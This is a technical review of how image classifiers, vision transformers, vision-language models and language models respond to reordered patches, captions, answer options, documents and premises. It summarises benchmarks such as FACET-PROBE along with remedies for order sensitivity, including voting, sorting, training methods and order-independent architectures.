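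Convolutional networks are not guaranteed to give the same output when image patches are shuffled, but one that averages local evidence might come close. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced such networks, called BagNets. A BagNet is a 50-layer ResNet with most of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, so that each unit in the last feature map covers only an image patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores every patch for every class, and the network averages the scores, so the arrangement of the patches does not affect the average.

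Shuffling tiles can still change a BagNet's answer, because its patches overlap and many of them cross the border between two tiles. Suppose the network scores a patch of width q at every position in a 224-by-224 image, and the grid has g tiles per side. As long as the patches fit into the tiles, the share of patches that stay intact is

((224 − g(q − 1)) / (224 − (q − 1)))²

| Patch width | 3-by-3 grid | 6-by-6 grid | 14-by-14 grid |
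|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| 17 pixels | 72% | 38% | 0% |
| 33 pixels | 44% | 3% | 0% |

Even a network that ignores arrangement can therefore fail a shuffle test if the tiles are small, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a convolutional network uses an object's overall layout.

### How far local evidence goes

A BagNet with 33-pixel patches ranked the correct ImageNet label among its top five for 87.6 per cent of images. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches did so for 80.5 per cent, about as good as AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Earlier models that counted local features reached at most 75 per cent.

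The patches with the highest scores show how this is possible. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for photographs.

These results show that most ImageNet photographs can be classified without using the arrangement of their parts, but ordinary networks might still use it. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on images scrambled by a texture-synthesis program, and its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the images hard to recognise. However, the program preserves statistics of a network's own features. They chose it because it suits VGG-16, and it doesn't work for ResNets.

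Another of their tests uses an exact relation. Let s be a BagNet's score for a class before the softmax, and let A and B be two regions more than one patch width apart. Then

s(x) − s(x without A and B) = [s(x) − s(x without A)] + [s(x) − s(x without B)]

In a network that scores image regions separately and adds the scores, if hiding a bicycle's front wheel lowers the total by 2 and hiding its back wheel lowers it by 1, hiding both must lower it by 3. VGG-16 came close to this for regions more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks deviated more, so they combine information from distant parts of the image to some extent.

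### Shuffled patches in transformers

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) cut ImageNet photographs into grids of different sizes and shuffled the tiles. DeiT, a family of vision transformers, lost less accuracy than convolutional networks. A version without position encodings was less accurate on intact images but less affected by the shuffling. Accuracy under shuffling was highest when the tiles matched the model's patches, in which case shuffling changes the positions of the patches but not their content.

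Naseer and colleagues attribute the tolerance to self-attention, which can combine information from anywhere in the image. Training also matters. When they trained DeiT and a ResNet on images with altered textures, DeiT was no more tolerant of shuffling than the ResNet. *TransMix* (2021) reports a 4.2 per cent gain under patch shuffling from its method of blending training images.

In a related test, Naseer and colleagues shrank photographs to 128 by 128 pixels and placed them in the corners of a black 224-by-224 frame. The small DeiT model classified 62.9 per cent correctly and a 50-layer ResNet 5.4 per cent. Each network's accuracy varied little between corners. The corner positions are 96 pixels apart, which is exactly six DeiT patches and three times the ResNet's total stride, so these are the easiest shifts for both networks. The small pictures and black frames probably explain the ResNet's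 failure more than position does.

Qin and colleagues regard tolerance to shuffling as a weakness. They trained a vision transformer only on shuffled images and tested it on intact ones. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 79.1 per cent, 5 percentage points below that of a normally trained model. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same kinds of objects, it scored 17 points lower than the normal model, a drop of nearly half. The features that survive shuffling are therefore enough for ordinary photographs but unreliable for other kinds of images. The experiment doesn't show how much a normally trained model depends on these features.

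They also trained models to spread their probability evenly over all classes when an image's patches had been scrambled, much as other researchers had done with shuffled sentences. When the scrambling consisted of rotating each patch separately, this training slightly raised one model's accuracy, from 77.6 to 78.2 per cent on ImageNet and from 20.3 to 21.4 per cent on ImageNet-R.

The opposite view is still common. *CODI* (2026), which introduces a training method for vision transformers, uses patch shuffling as a stress test in which higher accuracy is better, with grids of 1 to 196 tiles. Such a test needs a human baseline, because the original label is a reasonable answer as long as people can still recognise the object.

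### The dispute about texture

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues claimed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat's outline with a chair's surface. People usually named the object that matched the shape, while the networks tended to name the one that matched the texture. The claim became widely accepted and fitted with the success of BagNets.

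*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises the design of that experiment. The "textures" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and they filled the background as well as the object, which gave the texture more area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The experiment also measured which cue a network favours when cues conflict, but the network may depend on a different cue in ordinary photographs.

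Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time. They shuffled tiles to disrupt shape, smoothed the image to reduce texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. The people viewed each image for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of their accuracy on unaltered images the people and networks kept after each change.

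| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

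Smoothing the texture hurt the networks far less than the 6-by-6 shuffle did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and have no inherent texture bias.

However, the comparison between shape and texture is uneven. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture information, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape information, so a network that relied equally on both would lose more accuracy from the shuffle. The tiles were also only about 37 pixels wide, so even a BagNet with 33-pixel patches would have had nearly all its patches disturbed. The results undermine the claim that these networks rely on texture alone, but they don't establish how much the networks rely on texture relative to shape.

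The evidence about training is stronger. With no change in architecture, better training raised ResNet-50's score on the 6-by-6 shuffle from 28 to 62 per cent, level with the vision transformer. Better training doesn't always help, since EfficientNet also had modern training and scored only 24 per cent. The scores also depend on the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if its probability was above 0.5. When the highest-scoring category was accepted instead, ResNet-50 with basic training scored 36 per cent rather than 28.

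The human scores also help interpret other shuffle tests. People recognised nearly everything after a 3-by-3 shuffle and about three quarters after a 6-by-6 shuffle, so a network that keeps its label in these cases is often doing only what a person would do. Tests with much finer grids would need their own human baseline.

The subject of the image also matters. On ImageNet, shuffling impaired recognition unusually little for classes such as corn, guacamole and stone walls, which look much the same in any arrangement. Networks trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks for medical images depended more on colour.

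For some tasks, the arrangement of image patches hardly matters. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained and tested on shuffled images identified which model had generated them with 99.43 per cent accuracy when the tiles were 32 pixels wide and 92.49 per cent when they were 8 pixels wide. But *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) found that training on shuffled images harmed most detectors of generated images, including two convolutional networks, and that some failed to learn. Only a detector based on CLIP benefited.

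### Measuring how much position matters

Whether a classifier should ignore position depends on the images. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) compare two datasets at opposite extremes. EuroSAT contains satellite images, in which a river or motorway can appear anywhere. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, each labelled with its middle digit, so a photograph of 371 is labelled 7. Swapping the tiles that contain the 3 and the 7 changes the correct label to 3, so the classifier should change its answer.

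Their measure, Position-SHAP, estimates how much of a vision transformer's output is due to its position encodings. It builds on SHAP, a method that replaces parts of the input with typical values and records how the output changes. This doesn't work directly for position encodings, which are the same for every image and so have no other typical value. Bruintjes and van Gemert therefore shuffle the encodings among the patches. If φ(P) is the contribution of the encodings and φ(I) that of the image, the score is

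Position-SHAP = φ(P) / (φ(P) + φ(I))

A score of 0.4 means that the method attributes 40 per cent of the total to position.

To check the measure, the researchers shrank small photographs and placed them in the corners of a larger frame. Some classes always appeared in the same corner and others in a random one. As expected, the classes with a fixed corner scored higher, although the two groups' scores overlapped. A model needs some position information even for objects that can appear anywhere, because it must know which patches are neighbours.

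They then trained small vision transformers on five image datasets. Removing the position encodings improved accuracy on EuroSAT but greatly reduced it on SVHN. The effect on three datasets of ordinary photographs fell in between, probably because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Models pretrained on all of ImageNet scored about the same as models trained on a small part of it, so more photographs of the same kind didn't make position less important.

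Position information can still help a model classify satellite images. With no encodings and some other adjustments, accuracy on EuroSAT rose from 90.7 to 92.4 per cent, but with rotary encodings it reached 93.4 per cent. Rotary encodings represent the distance between patches, which could help a model follow a road or river wherever it lies in the image.

The measure is also too slow for routine testing. On one test set, it took over 11 hours, compared with about eight seconds for an ordinary run. Bruintjes and van Gemert acknowledge that training models with different encodings and comparing their accuracy is still faster.

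### Captions in the wrong order

Models such as CLIP turn an image and a caption into embeddings and score how well they match. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether these scores depend on word order. For a picture of a horse eating grass, the model had to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". They used 23,937 such tests of relations and another 28,748 that swapped the attributes of two objects, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door".

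Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. In the tests with swapped descriptions, CLIP chose correctly in 62 per cent of cases, FLAVA in 73 per cent, X-VLM in 87 per cent and BLIP in 88 per cent. In the tests on relations, BLIP averaged 66 per cent for spatial relations such as "behind" but 56 per cent for verbs, while CLIP averaged 56 per cent for spatial relations and 61 per cent for verbs.

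Ignoring word order can't explain FLAVA's score of 25 per cent on relations. A model that ignores order gives both captions the same score, so it is right about half the time if ties are broken at random. A model that is wrong three times out of four must respond to order but tend to score the wrong order higher. The phrase "bag of words" therefore fits CLIP's results better than FLAVA's. According to the title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), even CLIP behaves this way only when it compares images with text, not within either one alone.

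In another test, the models had to pick the original caption from five versions, four of them with words or groups of words rearranged. BLIP's score was close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and FLAVA's was lower.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute these results to how such models learn. In training, a model must match a batch of images to their captions. If only one image in the batch shows a horse on grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find its caption, whatever their order. The usual test, finding the right caption for an image in a large collection, has the same weakness. When the researchers shuffled the words of every caption, or cut every image into nine tiles and shuffled those, most models did only slightly worse. They therefore fine-tuned CLIP with reordered captions and very similar images as additional wrong answers, and its scores on the new tests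 improved significantly.

### Captions that can be judged without the image

A model may pass these tests without using the image. A program that has only the two captions can reject the one in which grass eats a horse, because it is implausible. Some of the rearranged captions are also ungrammatical, such as "a green chair remarkable scene with a blue ball behind". SugarCrepe, a 2023 paper that introduced a caption test of the same name, showed that text-only models could pick out many of the altered captions in earlier tests.

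This makes high scores hard to interpret. Suppose a text-only program recognises the sensible caption in 60 per cent of the pairs and picks at random in the rest. It will be right 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of the time without any image. A vision-language model that also scores 80 per cent may have matched the caption to the picture, or it may only have rejected odd sentences. Fine-tuning on reordered captions makes this worse, because the model can learn to recognise traces of the reordering in the text.

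Low scores are still informative because the clues in the text only make the test easier. A model that scores near chance despite them has used neither the clues nor the image. CLIP's poor results on relations are therefore better evidence than the improvement after fine-tuning.

A tester can estimate the size of the problem by running the same captions through a text-only model, or through the original model with a blank image. It is better to use two images for each pair of captions, with each caption correct for one image. For example, one photograph could show a dog behind a tree and the other a tree behind a dog. A program that ignores the images and judges only how plausible the captions sound picks the same caption both times, so it gets exactly one photograph right. It scores zero if the tester counts a pair as passed only when both answers are right.

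## Reordered answer options, documents and premises

Swapping two answer options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change the question, whereas swapping two nouns in a caption can change what it describes. A language model should therefore pick the same option in either order. Order usually shouldn't matter either for the worked examples in a prompt, the premises of an argument, or the passages that a search system retrieves to help the model answer. A tester can shuffle any of these sets and require the answer to stay the same. This invariance is desired but not guaranteed in ordinary language models.

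The relation may not hold when the order carries information. "None of the above" only makes sense as the last option, and "What does the second image show?" has a different answer after the images are swapped. Search systems usually put the best match first, so a model that gives more weight to the first document isn't clearly wrong.

Early studies found that results depended on the order of several kinds of input. Yao Lu and colleagues reported in 2021 that the order of worked examples affected results, and that no order was best for every model or task. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found a similar sensitivity to the order of answer options, and Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information in the middle of long texts poorly. Xinyun Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that the order of premises also mattered. However, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order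 Fairness*, point out that later studies did not always find the weakness in the middle of long texts, so moving important passages to the start or end is not a dependable fix.

### Positions, masks and option letters

When an answer option moves from first to third place in a language model's prompt, its tokens get different position encodings, and the causal mask now lets them attend to two options that used to come later.

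Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested how these two causes interact. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older vision-language model, on 75 four-option questions, with the options in all 24 orders. Then they tied the position indices, the mask or both to the content of the options, so that each option kept the same indices wherever it appeared.

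| Tied to content | Same answer in all 24 orders |
|---|---|
| Neither | 49.3% |
| Positions only | 20.0% |
| Mask only | 26.7% |
| Both | 96.0% |

Fixing only the positions or only the mask made the model less stable, probably because this created a mismatch between them that never occurs in training. Fixing both nearly removed the effect of order, but average accuracy fell from 38.9 to 32.4 per cent.

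Option letters add to the sensitivity to order. LLaVA gave the same answer in every order for only 17.3 per cent of 191 questions when it had to choose a letter. Comparing the probabilities of the options' texts instead raised the figure to 46.1 per cent, and removing the letters from the prompt raised it to 61.3 per cent. A preference for a certain place in the list cannot explain one of the remaining failures, in which the model switched from the correct answer, "Mickey Mouse", to "Bugs Bunny" even though "Mickey Mouse" stayed in second place and only the wrong options moved.

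### Sets whose order is irrelevant by definition

The order in which a set's elements are listed does not affect whether the set contains a given element. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on 22 sets of four words or numbers, such as the four suits of a pack of cards. They listed each set in every order and asked about elements that were in it, elements they had just removed from it, and unrelated ones. They phrased each question in 2,880 ways, some in English and some as Python code, which produced more than 8.7 million prompts per model.

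Accuracy ranged from 94.7 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B to 99.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. The errors depended partly on order. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly that "(Hearts, Clubs, Spades)" does not contain "East", but answered incorrectly when Clubs and Spades were swapped. Even some questions in Python code got inconsistent answers.

A few per cent of the questions received different answers in different orders, well above the overall error rate. Hergert and colleagues take this as a sign that many sets have particular orders that cause failures. As with any flip rate, though, part of the gap comes from the number of orders. If each order had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of an error, 11 per cent of the questions with four-element sets would be inconsistent. The observed share is lower, which suggests that the errors cluster in certain questions.

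### FACET-PROBE

The broadest test of order so far is FACET-PROBE, which Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) describe in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*. It covers 18 models that accept both text and images, six of them commercial and twelve openly available, with 12 datasets and more than 400,000 model runs. The researchers reordered five kinds of item:

- the answer options of a multiple-choice question
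- short passages of evidence
- whole documents in a ranked list of search results
- the images that accompany a question
- mixed sequences of text, tables and images

The researchers ran each question in six orders, drawn at random but identical for all models. If fewer than six orders existed, they used all of them and repeated some. A question with two documents has only two orders, so some of its six runs had identical inputs, and any change in output between those runs could only be noise.

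For answer options, the program compares the content of the chosen option, not its letter. If the options are "A. Oslo, B. Lima" in one run and "A. Lima, B. Oslo" in the next, a model that answers "A" both times has changed its answer from Oslo to Lima, and a model that switches from "A" to "B" has chosen Oslo both times.

The researchers also removed questions that referred to an image's position, because reordering the images could change the correct answer. This removed 52 of the 70 questions in one image collection, Mantis-Eval, but 5 of the 200 in the other, MedFrameQA, which contains medical questions.

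Answers about mixed sequences are often whole paragraphs, so another language model judged whether the six answers were equivalent. Judge models from different companies agreed moderately to well. On questions with short known answers, the judge found changes 5 to 11 percentage points more often than a direct check for answers that switched between right and wrong. Part of that gap is legitimate, because the direct check misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

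### Flip rates in May 2026

The table gives the flip rate over six orders for nine of the 18 models. The last column is the mean over the five kinds of order.

| Model | Options | Passages | Documents | Images | Mixed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 17% | 20% | 13% | 14% | 26% | 18% |
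| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 28% | 33% | 21% | 30% | 26% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23% | 40% | 27% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 27 billion parameters | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% | 31% |
| MedGemma, 4 billion | 57% | 58% | 34% | 19% | 77% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 0.8 billion | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% | 62% |
| All 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% | 35% |

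No model was invariant to order. Gemini-Pro 3.1, the best model, changed its answer at least once in six runs on 13.4 per cent of questions, so the chance that any single reordering changes an answer must be lower. The abstract mistakenly describes this figure as a percentage "of trials". The margin of error for a single dataset of 150 questions was about 8 percentage points, so small differences between the leading models on any one dataset are unreliable.

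Order had almost no effect on some tasks. With the Gemini models, reordering the worked examples changed at most 0.5 per cent of results on school mathematics problems but 32 to 54 per cent on programming problems. Reordering the descriptions of available software tools never changed the choice of tool when the request clearly fitted one of them, but changed it more than half the time on a harder set of requests.

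Paruchuri and colleagues accessed all the models between 4 and 25 May 2026, so their results don't cover any model released since. The 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues tested small open models that are even older.

### How much of the flipping is noise?

Paruchuri and colleagues estimated the noise floor by running the same order six times on the two Gemini models at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the output. They report eight of twelve combinations of model and dataset as verified. Two of the eight used Mantis-Eval, most of which had failed the position screen, so six remain. The next table shows four of these six.

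| Dataset and model | Six different orders | Same order six times | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA (images), Pro | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| MedFrameQA (images), Flash | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| MedXpertQA (passages), Pro | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| MedXpertQA (passages), Flash | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

Paruchuri and colleagues call the excess "substantial", but for Flash it makes up less than a third of the flip rate in both rows. The MedFrameQA test has at most 195 questions, so 4 points correspond to about eight questions, and the excess was published without a margin of error. In the other two combinations, which use multiple-choice exam questions, the excess makes up 51 to 75 per cent of the flip rate.

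The commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no such control, and their reasoning versions don't accept a temperature setting. A separate check with three identical calls found disagreement in 6 per cent of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29 per cent for ChatGPT 5.5, which is more than ChatGPT 5.5's average flip rate over six orders. The disagreement and flip rates may come from different questions, so subtracting one from the other would not be reliable. However, taking the majority answer from three calls for each order changed the commercial models' flip rates by no more than 4 points, which suggests that noise did not cause most of the flips.

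Order therefore affects the Gemini models, but the 13.4 per cent figure mixes this effect with noise in unknown proportions. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, noise accounts for most of the flips. The researchers also measured the swing in accuracy between orders after removing the noise. By that measure, the open models were three to four times as sensitive to order as the Gemini models, so noise doesn't explain the gap between them.

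### Capability and confidence

More capable models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.95 between estimated ability and mean flip rate across the 18 models (−1 would be a perfectly reversed ranking). But the researchers estimated ability from the same runs that gave the flip rates, and several models come from the same family, so the correlation is a less reliable guide to other models. In the Qwen family, the mean flip rate without the mixed sequences fell from 57 per cent at 0.8 billion parameters to 29 per cent at 27 billion. In the InternVL family, it fell only from 37 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 33 per cent at 38 billion.

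A low flip rate doesn't imply ability, because a model that always gave the same answer would never flip when images changed places. In that test, MedGemma with 4 billion parameters had a lower flip rate than ChatGPT 5.4-mini (19 against 31 per cent). The option test is harder to pass with a constant answer, because a model that always answers "A" changes its choice whenever a different option moves to first place.

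Paruchuri and colleagues also prompted seven models to state their confidence in their answers to medical questions. A stated confidence of 90 per cent implies a 10 per cent chance of error, and the flip rates exceeded this implied error by 9 to 62 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, since the stated confidence was for a single answer and the flip rate covers six. Still, a user can't rely on stated confidence to identify the answers that depend on order.

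### Voting, sorting and prompting

A developer can make any deterministic model exactly invariant by running it on every order and combining the results. If f gives the model's scores for the options, matched by content, then the average over all n! orders of an input x is

g(x) = (1/n!) Σ f(πx)

where π runs over all permutations. As in global average pooling, another starting order only rearranges the terms, so g stays the same. Majority voting works for the same reason, provided that a fixed rule independent of order settles ties. The cost grows quickly, from 24 runs for four options to 720 for six documents and more than 3.6 million for ten options. Voting over a random selection of orders is cheaper but no longer exact.

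Voting removes the inconsistency but doesn't make the model much more accurate. When Cheng and colleagues had three small models vote over all possible orders (2 to 24), accuracy changed by less than one percentage point from the average over single orders. For the Gemini models in FACET-PROBE, voting over three orders raised accuracy from 62.9 to 64.8 per cent, and voting over six raised it to 64.0 per cent. Running the model twice and referring disagreements to a person or another system worked about as well. The two answers agreed for 80 per cent of questions, and 64.8 per cent of those shared answers were right.

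Sorting the items alphabetically before they reach the model is also exact and needs only one run. The model then receives identical input for every original order, so the flip rate can't exceed the noise floor. But the model is still as sensitive to order as before, and if alphabetical order suits a question badly, the model will get that question wrong every time. Other methods search for an order that works well. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, two of these improved accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Placing the relevant document first raised accuracy from 58.7 to 62.5 per cent on one dataset, but this requires knowing which document contains the answer.

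Telling a model to ignore the order had almost no effect in either study. Having Gemini-Pro rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering cut its flip rate on medical passages from 30 to 18 per cent, but this didn't help Gemini-Flash or either model on visual mathematics problems. Raising Gemini-Pro's reasoning allowance from 1,000 to 24,000 tokens reduced its flip rate on the medical passages from 41 to 28 per cent. Longer reasoning made no clear difference on easier exam questions.

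### Training for stable answers

Shuffling the items within training examples is like training an image classifier on shifted crops. It improves invariance but doesn't guarantee it. Chu and colleagues found that it can also teach a model to be consistently wrong. They compared it with their own method, DGAO, which uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers during training and a reward makes the good ones more likely.

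The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B over eight orders per question. Agreement is the share of the eight answers that match the most common one, which makes it more lenient than one minus the flip rate. SearchQA and SQuAD require answers from retrieved documents, and GSM8K contains mathematics problems preceded by worked examples.

| Training | SearchQA accuracy | Agreement | SQuAD accuracy | Agreement | GSM8K accuracy | Agreement |
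|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order per question | 58.7% | 81.2% | 73.7% | 89.0% | 22.9% | 56.8% |
| Eight orders per question | 56.3% | 86.5% | 58.1% | 82.6% | 14.4% | 58.0% |
| DGAO | 62.5% | 84.7% | 75.4% | 89.6% | 23.2% | 58.5% |

DGAO avoided the loss of accuracy, but most of its gains in agreement are small, and it is still far from exactly invariant to order. It needs a first round of ordinary training and then many generated answers, though the finished model runs at its usual speed.

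Chu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a reward with two parts, one for stability and one for accuracy. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, G the average of R over the eight orders of a question, and b the average over all questions in the batch. The combined signal is

α(G − b) + (1 − α)(R − G)

They set α to 0.5, so G cancels and leaves (R − b)/2. A correct answer therefore gets the same reward whether the model was right in all eight orders or in only one, so this setting doesn't reward stability separately. In the usual method, which corresponds roughly to α = 0, a question that the model gets right in every order contributes nothing to training, because R equals G each time. DGAO still reinforces the correct answers to such a question. Agreement may have improved simply because the model was right in more orders.

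### Order-independent designs

A more thorough remedy removes the order of the items from the model's calculation. Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM (2025) replaces the usual position encoding and causal mask with versions that treat the options as a set. Set-Based Prompting, an earlier method for text models, also changes the positions and the mask. Cheng and colleagues adapted this approach to models that process images.

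Suppose a question ends at index 9 and the options are "Oslo", "Lima" and "New Delhi", with one token per word. The options would normally occupy indices 10, 11 and 12 to 13. In the new design, every option starts at index 10, and the text after the options continues at 12. Tokens in one option can't attend to tokens in another, but the text after the options can attend to all of them. Reordering the options then moves their indices and their parts of the mask with them. This satisfies the exact relation for transformers in which tokens, indices and mask move together, so the answer can't change in exact arithmetic.

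Rounding weakens the guarantee in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, LLaVA gave the same answer in all 24 orders for 93.3 per cent of the 75 diagnostic questions. The figure rose to 100 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic, and also in 16-bit arithmetic when the program always added the attention terms in the same order. A tester can therefore use this design to check the code, and any answer that changes with the order in 32-bit arithmetic deserves investigation.

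The change also makes the input unlike anything in the model's training. To recover accuracy, Cheng and colleagues used distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the output of another. The unmodified model scored the options of about 1,600 training questions in their original order, and the modified model learned to match those scores. Training updated only small additions to the attention layers. The results below are averages over three small models and eight tests, including some with reordered images and examples.

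| | Average accuracy | Right in every order | Same answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.3% | 53.3% | 73.2% |
| Shared positions | 63.3% | 62.5% | 97.4% |
| Shared positions and distillation | 66.2% | 65.6% | 98.2% |

The flip rate fell from 26.8 to 1.8 per cent with a single run per question, and it fell in every test. Average accuracy improved less consistently. For InternVL, almost all of the improvement came from one set of 153 questions that compare two books, where accuracy rose from 53 to 80 per cent. LLaVA's average accuracy fell from 57.1 to 56.4 per cent. Users also need access to the model's weights, which rules out commercial models.

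Blocking attention between items can remove information the model needs. When the two items were an image and the question about it, blocking lowered average accuracy by 16 points before any distillation. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the image and question attend to each other, which recovered 11 of the 16 points and is equally invariant to order in exact arithmetic.

PINE, another design, changes the attention mechanism and reassigns positions. The title of the paper introducing it describes this as "eliminating" position bias. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, however, PINE lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on SearchQA from 58.7 to 52.2 per cent and the agreement between orders from 81.2 to 75.3 per cent. An exactly invariant model would have agreement close to 100 per cent, so something in that test, perhaps the implementation or rounding, must have broken the invariance. The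 figures also come from the developers of a competing method, and are weak evidence against PINE itself.

### Can a transformer restore the order itself?

A model could also become invariant by sorting the items internally before using them. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with a causal mask can't do this, whatever its depth and weights. In the proof's task, the input is a description of the permutation followed by the shuffled items, one row each. The model has to write the items in their original order into a block of consecutive rows within its internal vectors.

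Suppose the original order is A, B, C and the model receives C, A, B. To restore the order within the same three rows, the model must write B in the second row. But B arrives in the third row, and the causal mask prevents the second row from using anything in the third. Undoing any change of order requires moving at least one item to an earlier row in this way, so adding layers doesn't help.

The model in the proof has attention layers without the feedforward networks that normally follow them, and it uses a simple label for each position. The main restriction is that the result must fit into the rows of the input. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a language model could write out the restored order in its answer, where each new token can attend to the entire input. It also doesn't rule out invariant answers, because a model can combine the items without sorting them, as the designs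 with shared positions do.

Alur and colleagues give two workarounds. One is to remove the causal mask, after which two layers are enough. The first layer labels each item with its position in the original order, and in the second layer each position retrieves the item that belongs there. In an experiment with ten items, a trained model with the mask did no better than guessing, while one without it had an error close to zero.

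The other workaround keeps the mask and adds blank "scratch" tokens after the input. These tokens can attend to all the items, so the model can write the sorted list in their rows. This proof, too, does not show that training would find suitable weights. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens of a written chain of reasoning may help models partly in this way, even when their content is unimportant. Reasoning did help most models in OrderProbe restore scrambled expressions, and it reduced Gemini-Pro's flips on medical passages. But neither result tests the suggestion, because the reasoning in both cases also had meaningful content.
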